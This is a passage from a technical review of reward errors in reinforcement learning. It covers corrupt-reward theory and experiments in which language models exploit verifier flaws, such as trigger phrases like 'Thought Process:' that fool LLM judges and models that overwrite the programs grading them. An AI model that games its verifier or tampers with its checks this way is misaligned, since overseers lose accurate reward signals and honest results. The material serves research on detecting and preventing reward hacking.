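If the agent can draw fresh rewards for the same output and average them, selection effects from errors independent of quality shrink toward zero. With N fresh rewards, the excess from picking the best of ten falls in proportion to 1/√N, from 1.54 at N = 1 to 0.49 at N = 10. Kwa and colleagues' counterexample also disappears, because the error for each output averages zero. Heavy-tailed errors take more rewards to average out. If errors above t have probability 1/t³, averaging ten rewards makes a given large error about a hundred times rarer, but the tail keeps its shape, so a high enough threshold still selects for errors.

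| Effect | If each reward has a fresh error | If the error is fixed for each output |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser's curse and regressional Goodhart | Shrinks with repeated sampling | Stays, but stronger selection still helps |
| Heavy-tailed errors | Shrinks, more slowly at the extremes | Stays, and strong selection gains nothing |
| Zero-mean errors that depend on quality | Shrinks with repeated sampling | Stays, and selection can stall |
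| Trigger that the verifier accepts | Stays | Stays |

Resampling verdicts does not remove a trigger, even when the verifier is random. If a model verifier accepts a stock phrase 60% of the time, averaging a hundred verdicts will give the phrase a score of about 60%, still above the 57.4% for honest attempts.

A deterministic verifier gives the same answer the same score every time, so resampling can't average out its errors. These fixed errors can still act like newly drawn noise during training, because a language model rarely writes the same long answer twice. They largely cancel across similar answers when the wrongly scored answers have nothing in common, as in Cai and colleagues' hashing scheme, but they add up when those answers share a feature the model can reproduce.

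## What can be proved when rewards may be wrong in particular states

Resampling cannot remove an error tied to a state, such as one caused by glare on a tile. Everitt and colleagues developed a general theory of such errors in 2017. They proved that no agent can learn reliably if the reward in any state may be wrong in any way. They also proved that two natural kinds of agent can fail almost completely when the reward is wrong in only two states.

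### The corrupt reward decision process

A corrupt reward Markov decision process is an ordinary one with a corruption function added. Each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1, and the agent observes

r̃(s) = κₛ( r(s) )

where κₛ is the corruption function for that state. (Everitt and colleagues write it as C, which here stands for the confusion matrix.) Where the sensor works, κₛ leaves every reward as it is. In the shower that short-circuits the house robot's sensor, κₛ turns every reward into 1.

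The same function can describe a badly chosen score. In 2016 Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. If the designers wanted the boat to win races, circling has a high observed reward and a true reward of 0.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance in true reward. An agent's regret over t steps is the true reward that the best policy for its environment would collect, minus the true reward the agent collects. The agent knows only that its environment belongs to a certain class, and its worst-case regret is its largest regret in any environment in that class.

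### The No Free Lunch theorem

If the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function, the No Free Lunch theorem implies that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image that has the same states and transitions. The true reward in the mirror image is 1 − r(s), and its corruption function is

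κₛ⁻(x) = κₛ(1 − x)

The observed reward in the mirror image is κₛ⁻(1 − r(s)) = κₛ(r(s)), the same as in the original, so an agent behaves the same way in both environments. The true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at every step, so an agent that collects G over t steps in the original collects t − G in the mirror image.

Let M be the highest return that any policy can get in the original and m the lowest. The policy that gets m does best in the mirror image, with a return of t − m. The agent's regrets are therefore

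original: M − G

mirror image: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

They add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m. In the environment where M − m is largest, this difference is the worst-case regret of the worst possible agent, which completes the proof.

For example, suppose the shower always reads 1 and the kitchen always reads 0. Either both readings are right or both are reversed. A robot that spends a share f of its time in the shower loses 1 − f per step in the first case and f in the second. The larger of these losses is smallest, at 0.5, when the robot chooses a room by tossing a coin.

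Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, turns the proof into a game with two buttons, one of which gives a point. After four rounds the scorekeeper's reports flip. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started to lie, and both explanations predict the same reports in every later round. Independently checking one of those rounds settles the question, because under the rules a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops. With a checked round in the prompt, the language model Qwen2.5-72B identified every lying scorekeeper but called an honest one a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed. In the environments the theorem covers, a check would help much less, because checking the reward in one state gives no information about errors in the others.

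### Failure in an easy world with two wrong states

The theorem allows any corruption at all, so Everitt and colleagues next make the problem much easier:

- Some states are safe, meaning that their rewards are always correct. At most q of the other states, the risky ones, are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High true rewards are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

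The paper acknowledges that agents outside toy problems can rarely stay wherever they like, but a negative result is stronger if it holds even in an easy world. The paper does not assume that observed and true rewards differ only slightly, because all its examples violate that assumption.

They consider an RL agent, which maximises expected observed reward, and a CR (corrupt reward) agent, which maximises expected true reward. The CR agent starts with a prior probability for each environment in the class and treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones, so it would leave the shower if it concluded that the reading there was probably false.

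Their Theorem 16 shows that both agents can still do badly. For any q above 1 and any number of risky states n ≥ q, some class of environments meets all the assumptions but gives both agents a worst-case regret per step that tends to 1 − 1/n.

For example, a robot is in a house with five risky rooms and can walk from any room to any other in one step. It can trust the rewards it sees in the safe states, but they are all 0.2, so it has little reason to stay there. It visits every room, sees the rewards in the second column and settles in the room it considers best. The other columns give possible true rewards that fit the same observations.

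| Room | Observed reward | True rewards that hurt a robot in the shower | True rewards that hurt a robot in the kitchen | True rewards that hurt a robot in the cellar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Study | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hall | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cellar | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The RL agent settles in the shower. The CR agent might do the same, or might prefer the kitchen if its prior makes it distrust perfect rewards. Whichever room it chooses, there is a world with at most two corrupt rooms in which that room is worth 0.2 and another is worth 1, so the regret is 0.8 per step, which is 1 − 1/5.

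The CR agent's caution doesn't help because a Bayesian agent learns which hypothesis is right only if the hypotheses predict different observations, and these worlds predict the same ones. If the robot's prior makes a correct shower reading ten times as likely as a swap with the cellar, that ratio will be the same after a million steps. The robot can observe the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so nothing it sees elsewhere contradicts that reading. This would change if it could get feedback about a state from other states.

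For the CR agent, the theorem assumes a prior under which, in at least one environment, one room is strictly better than the rest once the robot has seen every room. Almost all priors meet this condition.

Two corrupt states are enough no matter how many risky states there are. With 1,000 risky states, the regret is 0.999 per step. One corrupt state would not be enough in this house, because if the shower were worth 0.2 and the other rooms kept their observed values, two of the five rooms would be worth less than 0.3, and the third assumption allows at most 1.5 such rooms.

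Worst-case regret is arguably too harsh a standard, since the CR agent by construction does as well as possible on average over its prior. If the only possible worlds were the honest one and the swap, at odds of ten to one, the average regret from staying in the shower would be 0.8 / 11 ≈ 0.07 per step. But this low average depends on the prior being accurate. Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption occurred in states at random. This is also why they propose quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among states with high observed rewards.

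### Why a shared confusion matrix changes the result

Wang and colleagues write that their results "do not contradict" the No Free Lunch theorem because they consider a stochastic noise model. There is no contradiction, but this is because they assume that all states share one confusion matrix, and randomness alone would not be enough. If each state had its own error rates, the corruption functions of Everitt and colleagues would be the special case in which every rate is 0 or 1, and the theorem would still apply.

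Suppose n states have fixed true rewards of 0 or 1, and each state has its own error rates. A state with an observed reward of 1 in 70% of visits could be a good state with a false negative rate of 0.3 or a bad state with a false positive rate of 0.7. Every state has two such explanations, so the data as a whole has 2ⁿ. If all states share the same error rates, only two explanations remain, depending on which group of states is good.

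These two are mirror images, as in the No Free Lunch proof, so Wang and colleagues also need a known C or a majority vote.

| | Everitt and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the error depends on | The state and its true reward | The true reward only |
| Reward on a second visit | The same as before | A fresh random draw |
| What is known in advance | A class of possible corruption functions | The confusion matrix |
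| Result | Every agent has at least half the maximum worst-case regret | Q-learning on surrogate rewards converges to the best policy |

Wang and colleagues call their noise model "not a very restrictive setting", but it excludes the shower. If a true reward of 0 is always observed as 1 in the shower, a shared matrix would make it 1 in every room. The model may suit a sensor with random electrical faults. Chen and colleagues' formal model has the same restriction, since the distribution of the observed reward depends only on the true reward.

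Giving each state its own known matrix would be an improvement, but it still would not recover the shower's true reward. Both rows of the shower's matrix are (0, 1), so its determinant is 0 and it has no inverse. An agent that knew this matrix would learn only that it should ignore the reading.

### What repeated readings of one state reveal

Classification has the same problem when each example has its own confusion matrix. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that such a matrix cannot be identified without an added assumption, because more than one matrix fits the data.

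Several independent readings of the same outcome can reveal more than one reading on each of several visits. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, reproduces a proof by Liu and colleagues that uses the Kruskal rank of a matrix, the largest k for which any k of its rows are linearly independent. Suppose that p noisy labels of one example have independent errors, and that there are M classes. The labels determine the error rates, up to a renaming of the classes, if the Kruskal ranks of the p confusion matrices add up to at least

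2M + p − 1

With two classes, a matrix with nonzero J has rank 2. Three labels therefore give a total rank of 6, exactly the minimum required, while two labels give 4 and would need 5. For a robot whose mopping sometimes fails, three independent sensors checking the same tile after each attempt could therefore be enough to determine the error rates for that tile. The mirror-image solution, with the names of the two classes swapped, would still fit the data equally well.

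The shower's matrix has two identical rows, so its rank is 1. The ranks for p readings therefore add up to p, but the condition requires p + 3, so no number of readings satisfies it.

### Later results on errors in particular states

#### Smooth rewards and isolated errors

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent can find corrupt states if it has a measure of distance between states that meets two conditions. The true rewards of two states must never differ by more than the distance between the states, and corrupt states must violate this limit more than correct ones do. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they violate the limit, then marks them as corrupt, starting with the worst, until it reaches a state that doesn't conflict with any unmarked state. The paper proves that this algorithm finds exactly the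 corrupt states.

They tested this on a 25-cell grid, with true rewards that fall from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges. Two corners have an observed reward of 11 but a true reward of 6. Each of these corners conflicts with eight other cells, while no correct cell conflicts with more than two. PPO trained on the observed rewards went to one of these corners and ended with an average true reward of 48. With the algorithm, it reached 64, the same as PPO trained on true rewards, but needed about 1.8 times as many episodes.

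The mirror image of this grid violates their assumptions, because almost every cell would be corrupt even though the observed rewards vary smoothly. But the designer must supply the distance, which already contains much of what the agent would need to know about the true reward. The method would also miss a corrupt state whose reward is consistent with its neighbours'. Their guarantee of finding the best policy also requires that some best policy avoid all corrupt states, though the method succeeded in a second grid where no best policy does.

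Cheng and colleagues assume a different kind of smoothness, in which similar examples have similar confusion matrices, because people tend to mislabel similar-looking examples in the same way. This fits a sunlit patch better, since neighbouring tiles share the glare.

#### Limits on the number of errors

Another line of theory assumes a limit on how often errors occur, but not on where. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) gives a regret bound that grows roughly as C√T for T episodes, where C is now the number of corruptions. With 100 corrupted episodes out of 10,000, C√T is 10,000, as large as the number of episodes. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) improves the bound so that corruption adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. Neither result helps with the shower, because its sensor is wrong in every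 episode and C grows as fast as T.

#### Small differences in biased feedback

In a model by Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, feedback from people is biased on a fraction α of contexts. The proof compares two environments that differ only there, much as the No Free Lunch proof does, but the feedback differs slightly between them, by an amount ε. If an oracle flags the biased contexts, a learner can reduce its expected loss to η with at most

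log(D/η) / (2αε²)

queries, where D measures how much is at stake between the two environments. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, reducing the loss to a tenth of D takes up to about 11,500 queries. The number grows without limit as ε approaches 0, the case in which the two environments produce identical feedback, as mirror images do.

#### Rewards that are only slightly wrong

Even a small error in one state's reward can give a policy a higher observed reward but a lower true reward than another policy. Suppose the study in the five-room house has an observed reward of 0.7 and a true reward of 0.6, and all other rewards are correct. The observed rewards still rank the rooms correctly, but they can rank policies incorrectly. A robot that spends 60% of its time in the kitchen and 40% in the hall averages 0.64 in both observed and true reward. If it spends all its time in the study instead, its observed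 average rises to 0.7 and its true average falls to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version in 2022, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates. They call a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. If the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, for example by adjusting its action probabilities freely, two unhackable reward functions must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. For a finite set of policies, they found that unhackable pairs with different rankings exist under a mild condition. These results cover whether a harmful change of policy exists, but not how much damage it does or whether training would lead to it. In the study example, the loss is 0.04 and the best policy is still to stay in the shower.

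## Experiments in which models meet systematic reward errors

A worse policy can score higher under a wrong reward, but only experiments can show whether training leads to that policy. Egashira and colleagues tested this in controlled experiments by adding known errors to a perfect verifier.

### Known errors in an arithmetic task

Their task is to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so they could compare every observed reward with the true one throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every answer got the same reward. Each step used 64 new questions with four answers each. At the chosen difficulty, both models got about 20% of answers right before training and reached about 90% when trained with the perfect verifier.

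They then made the verifier wrong in one way at a time:

- It flips verdicts at random, for either 20% or 50% of the wrong answers or of the correct ones.
- It rejects correct answers that contain the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula. A second version rejects correct answers without the marker.
- It accepts near misses, meaning wrong answers whose distance from the truth is less than 0.1 times, or less than 1 times, the size of the true answer.
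- It accepts any output that contains a keyword, either "Certainly" or "python".

After training, the researchers tested each model on 500 new questions. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Verifier error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
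| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts errors below 0.1 | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts errors below 1 | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
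| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Random flips and systematic false negatives both delayed learning. Qwen ended within 3.4 points of the clean run with either kind of error, but OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected a random half of the model's correct answers.

In another experiment, even an extreme false negative error only delayed learning. The verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classed as English, so its false negative rate (FNR) started close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, because every answer that still earned a reward was correct.

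The near-miss and "Certainly" errors led to what Egashira and colleagues call a plateau, in which accuracy rises and then stalls well below the level reached with clean rewards. With near misses, almost every answer soon earned the same reward, so the model had almost nothing to learn from.

Some of the improvement before a plateau may come from less random word choices rather than better arithmetic. The untrained Qwen model answers 53.3% of questions correctly when its sampling temperature is lowered from 1 to 0.6, which makes its word choices less random. Training tends to have the same effect. The 64.3% that Qwen reached with "Certainly" is only 11 points above the untrained model's score at the lower temperature.

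### Why "Certainly" stalls learning and "python" destroys it

Either keyword earns a full reward, and a model could add either to an otherwise correct answer. With "Certainly", the model did roughly this, opening with the word and then working through the sum. With "python", it wrote code that would compute the sum but made up the output. In one example, it answered −033.054 when the right answer was 79.637.

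Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what else comes with the trigger in the model's own outputs. They call their measure conditional advantage. It is the average, over the outputs that contain the trigger, of the advantage each would have had under the true rewards:

CA(t) = (1 / |Sₜ|) Σ A*(y)

The sum runs over Sₜ, the set of outputs containing the trigger t, and A* is the advantage computed from true rewards. If one of four answers is correct, its true advantage is 1.73 and that of each wrong answer is −0.58. The conditional advantage is then 0.58 for a phrase that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, and −0.58 for a phrase that appears only in wrong answers.

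They measured this for three-word phrases in 10,240 answers from the untrained model. They kept 149 phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of answers. They then made phrases into triggers one by one, in a separate training run of up to 300 steps for each. They ran all 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and about a quarter of the other 119. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Final true reward |
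|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Learning plateaued with phrases that accompany correct work, whether they were common or rare at the start. With phrases that accompany wrong answers, the result depended on how common the phrase was at the start. The model stopped writing "let me verify" and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier, but "Reason step by" came to dominate its outputs, and it ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

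The results for the four phrases don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary of this experiment, which is that the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and starting frequency. The product is negative for both of the last two phrases, yet one run had the best result and the other the worst.

A rare trigger that always earns the full reward should not disappear if only rewards matter. The likely explanation is a race between the trigger and honest learning. Let f be the trigger's frequency and a the share of other answers that pass. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of using the trigger, the gradient towards it is

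f (1 − f) (1 − a)

With a at 0.2, the gradient is 0.038 for a trigger in 5% of answers and 0.102 for one in 15%. Both gradients are eight times smaller once the other answers pass 90% of the time. Rewards for correct answers also make phrases that tend to appear in wrong answers less common. A common harmful trigger can therefore take over before the model has learned much arithmetic, while a rare one may not.

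The results for triggers that work only some of the time are consistent with the same explanation. When "python" earned a false reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse permanently. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. When the trigger worked 50% of the time, the models did not exploit it. A well-trained Qwen model passes about 86% of the time by doing the sum, which is more often than it would pass by using the 80% trigger.

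A model also cannot exploit a trigger it never produces. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" in this task, so its FPR stayed at 0 and it learned normally. Other triggers are hard to hit. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell in a certain range, the FPR mostly stayed below 0.3 and learning was only delayed. The exception was a range around 300, about the length that answers reach under clean training anyway.

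Errors can also interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the reward for "Certainly" with the rejection of English answers, including those that contained the word. Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed, whereas OLMo collapsed completely.

The main results held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for 250 steps.

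### A smaller error region that does more harm

A verifier with a lower starting FPR can even produce a less accurate model. If the right answer is 80, for example, a verifier that accepts answers within 10% of it accepts anything from 72 to 88. Egashira and colleagues cut such a region in half, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. The halved region contains fewer wrong answers, so the FPR started lower and J started higher. But the FPR still rose to nearly 1, and the models ended up less accurate than with the full region, with the largest gap for OLMo.

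They suggest that a one-sided region trains the model to overestimate or underestimate. If the correct sum is 80 and the model can only estimate it to within a few units, it does best under the two-sided rule by aiming at 80. If the verifier accepts only 80 to 88, an estimate aimed at 80 falls too low about half of the time, so aiming at 84 is safer. Training then moves the model away from the correct answer, even though the one-sided region is smaller.

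### Judges that accept empty answers

In practice, nobody plants the triggers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one when a training run went wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and output yes or no. During the run, Qwen2.5-7B's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or word fragments).

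After training, the researchers gave the model 5,000 new questions. In 94.26% of cases its entire answer was "Thought Process:", and in another 3% it was "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge scored these empty answers as about 90% correct. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 during training did not prevent the collapse.

Phrases like these are ordinary openings, so the model probably wrote them often from the start and only had to learn to stop there. They have the lowest possible conditional advantage as complete answers, since they never contain a solution. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the answer they are supposed to check. In support of this, the judges accepted far fewer empty answers when the prompt left out the question.

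The weakness varies between judges. On questions from many subjects, "Thought process:" fooled Qwen2.5-72B 67% of the time, GPT-4o 28.9% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5%. These measurements are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

This collapse occurred in a single run. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained against a Qwen3-30B judge with ten random seeds each on MATH and GSM8K. According to Gupta and Joshi, eight of the 20 runs collapsed, five of them on MATH. Empty outputs made up 88% of the false positives. With the same judge and the same problems, whether a run found the flaw and kept using it depended on chance.

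Verifiers that are not language models can also have exploitable flaws. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Helff and colleagues on logic puzzles, where the model is supposed to find a general rule but a deterministic program checks only whether the rule labels the given examples correctly. Models learned to list the labels one by one. From about step 250, the observed reward kept rising while the true reward stalled. In an experiment by Wu and Tang, the model could overwrite the program that graded its code. Phi-4-mini eventually overwrote it in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

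### Leaky unit tests that did little harm

Systematic false positives do not always lead to hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied unit tests that programmers actually use for training. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105. Among sampled programs from the untrained model that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extended ones.

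Zhang used GRPO to train two sets of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct models on the same 250 problems, with five seeds and 400 steps. One set got its rewards from the original tests and the other from the extended tests. Before collecting any data, Zhang registered the main comparison and the largest loss that would count as harmless, which was 1.5 points on new problems.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the leaky tests. On 292 new problems scored with the extended tests, the models trained with the leaky tests were only 0.20 points behind, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. The share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed about the same, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth in false positives, although for one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, the statistical test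 would probably have missed a rise of four points.

Three features of these errors explain why the models did not learn to exploit them.

First, each error is specific to one problem. An incorrect program that passes the three tests for sorting a list earns no reward on the next problem, so the model has no phrase or format that works everywhere. The mistakes also varied within a problem. In the largest group of recurring errors that Zhang examined, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different from one another.

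Correct programs also pass the tests, so when a group of eight answers contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both get the same reward and the update does not favour the wrong one. All of the positive advantage goes to wrong code only when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass. A nearly correct program is also probably not much easier to write than a correct one, whereas "Thought Process:" is trivial to write.

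Among programs that passed the leaky tests, untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs at least as often as trained models for 9 of the 11 recurring errors. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made instead of teaching them new ones.

Only about half of the false positives (47.6% for the Qwen model) were wrong programs. Many of the others failed the extended tests because those tests were faulty or too strict, so the true error rate was lower than they suggested. The models also gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems, which left little improvement for bad rewards to prevent. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. On new problems of the kind that the original tests check poorly, the Qwen model scored 1.6 points lower with the leaky rewards, but in a second family of models the difference went the other way.

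### Wrong answer keys that match the model's mistakes

With unit tests, a correct program usually still earns its reward. A wrong answer key is worse, because it rejects the correct answer and accepts one particular wrong one. It does the most harm if the model already tends to give that wrong answer.

Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this case in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, after earlier work had suggested that wrong answer keys hardly matter. Shao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a model trained entirely on wrong answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored within 5% of one trained on correct answers when tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. When Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers, 8 were correct. Often the problem had more than one right answer, or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.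 They removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems whose keys were actually wrong.

The same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on the cleaned-up wrong answer keys than a model trained on correct keys. It scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, two maths competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

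The model with wrong keys earned an average reward 149% higher than the model with correct keys, which makes sense because the wrong keys were its own earlier answers. Its outputs became shorter and less varied. Given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

#### Why knowing the error rates does not help

At a noise level of 50%, Zhu and Kang tried five improved training algorithms, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which they supplied with the true noise rates. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data.

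This is expected because the forward correction only subtracts the same constant, set by the average FNR, from every observed reward. The FNR is 0 on questions with a correct key and 1 on questions with a wrong key, so the average fits neither. The correction still rewards the model for matching a wrong key.

Separate rates for each question would help, but only if someone knew which keys were wrong. On a question with a wrong key, J = 1 − FPR − 1 = −FPR, so J is negative. The surrogate reward is then 1 for any rejected answer and

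−(1 − FPR) / FPR

for an answer that matches the key. If 40% of the model's wrong answers match it, this is −1.5. The formula is unbiased, since a correct answer always earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0 on average. But someone who knew that the key was wrong could simply discard the question.

#### Errors in a real data set

Zhu and Kang also tested answer keys with accidental human errors. They checked 600 examples by hand from BIRD, a data set for training models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected 372 (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected examples. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not consistently improve on plain GRPO, and it was clearly worse on GPT-OSS-120B.

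### What separates the outcomes

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of an error determines whether training is delayed, stalls or collapses, and that the error rate affects how much accuracy is lost in each case. They also point to the influence of what the model already tends to write and of the training setup, including how long training lasts, whether there is a KL penalty and how easily the model can earn reward honestly.

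They group the wrong keys with the leaky tests, as errors that the model cannot exploit. That is hard to reconcile with a reward 149% higher than on clean data. Zhu and Kang's model did exploit its wrong keys, but one question at a time. It lacked a single behaviour that earns a reward on every question, such as writing "Thought Process:". Such a behaviour can spread through all of a model's outputs and replace the skill the training was meant to teach. An error tied to one question can only teach a wrong answer to that question, although thousands of such errors still reinforce the model's bad habits.

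Average accuracy is at best a rough guide to the outcome. In a study by Yan and colleagues that the survey cites, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a model worse than it started, and judges with 92% or more improved it. About one in seven of the programs that passed Zhang's leaky tests should have failed, but the tests did no measurable harm. Egashira and colleagues' "python" trigger ruined training even though the initial false positive rate was very low.

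The evidence also covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 58 studies, 46 train a model, and 44 of those use one from the Qwen family. Trained models rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks are mathematical. Other model families can react differently. In a study by Khalifa and colleagues, which the survey also covers, models could overwrite the tests that graded them. After seeing a few examples of such cheating, two Qwen models began to cheat during training, while Llama-3.1-8B resisted.

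Some test scores may reflect memorization instead of learning. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of the problems word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, against 29.1 for correct rewards, but most of the gain from random rewards vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems. This affects Zhu and Kang's work less than most, because they also tested on competitions held after the model's release. Egashira and colleagues avoid the problem by generating new sums.

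Several central results also come from a single training run. If the chance of collapse is one half, as the MATH runs of Li and colleagues suggest, a researcher who trains one model will miss the flaw half the time, and one who trains three will miss it one time in eight.

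## Methods that help when errors depend on the agent's behaviour

A model that exploits a flaw in its verifier earns high observed rewards, so the training curve does not reveal the problem. Someone has to check the outputs directly and keep checking as the model changes.

### Auditing the current policy's outputs

A verifier's error rates can depend heavily on the model it checks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which a verifier without reference answers had a false positive rate of 0.32 on weaker models and 0.83 on stronger ones. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Egashira and colleagues could measure them at every step, on the 256 training outputs, because a program could compute the correct sums. In most tasks no such program exists, so a person or an expensive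 model has to audit a sample of outputs.

Exploitable false positives are accepted outputs, so a random audit of accepted outputs can find them. If 5% of accepted outputs are wrong, an audit of n of them misses every error with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 4.8% at n = 59. Finding no errors in 59 audited outputs therefore rules out an error share above 5% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a share above 1% at the same confidence takes 299 outputs with no errors.

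The FPR is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, not the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts 600 of 1,000 outputs, 30 of them wrong, and rejects 400, 20 of them correct. The FPR is 30 / (30 + 380) = 7%. Later in training, it accepts 900 outputs, 45 of them wrong, and rejects 100, 20 of them correct. Still, 5% of accepted outputs are wrong, but the FPR is now 45 / (45 + 80) = 36%. Calculating the FPR requires auditing both accepted and rejected outputs.

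Audits should be frequent, because a trigger becomes easier to find as it spreads. In the earlier example, where the verifier always accepts outputs that use the trigger, an audit of 59 accepted outputs would have a 64% chance of including one that uses it when 1% of all outputs do, and would almost certainly include one when 10% do.

#### Auditing suspicious outputs more often

Auditors can save effort by concentrating on outputs that look suspicious, provided they weight the results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accepted outputs are unusually short. The auditor checks each short output with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.05, and finds 20 wrong short outputs and one other wrong output. The unweighted error share is 21 out of about 95, or 22%. Dividing each error by its probability of being checked gives

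20 / 0.5 + 1 / 0.05 = 60

wrong outputs, or 6%. This estimate is unbiased because a wrong output with audit probability p counts as 1/p when the auditor checks it and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1. Cai and colleagues use the same weighting, known as the Horvitz–Thompson correction, when they recheck a tenth of the rejected answers.

The probability has to be above zero for every output, including the accepted answers that Cai and colleagues never recheck.

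The gain in precision depends on how many of the wrong outputs are in the group suspected of errors. If 40 of the 60 wrong outputs are short, the estimated number of wrong outputs has a standard deviation of about 20, compared with 24 for a uniform audit of the same size. If all 60 are short, the standard deviation is about 8.

### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

An audit before training can also indicate which flaw the model will exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, define the exposure of a flaw as

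exposure = N · p · FPR

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is how often the starting model writes the flawed pattern, and the FPR is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure is therefore the expected number of false rewards per step. With 256 answers per step, a phrase that appears in 1.2% of answers and passes 63% of the time has an exposure of 1.9.

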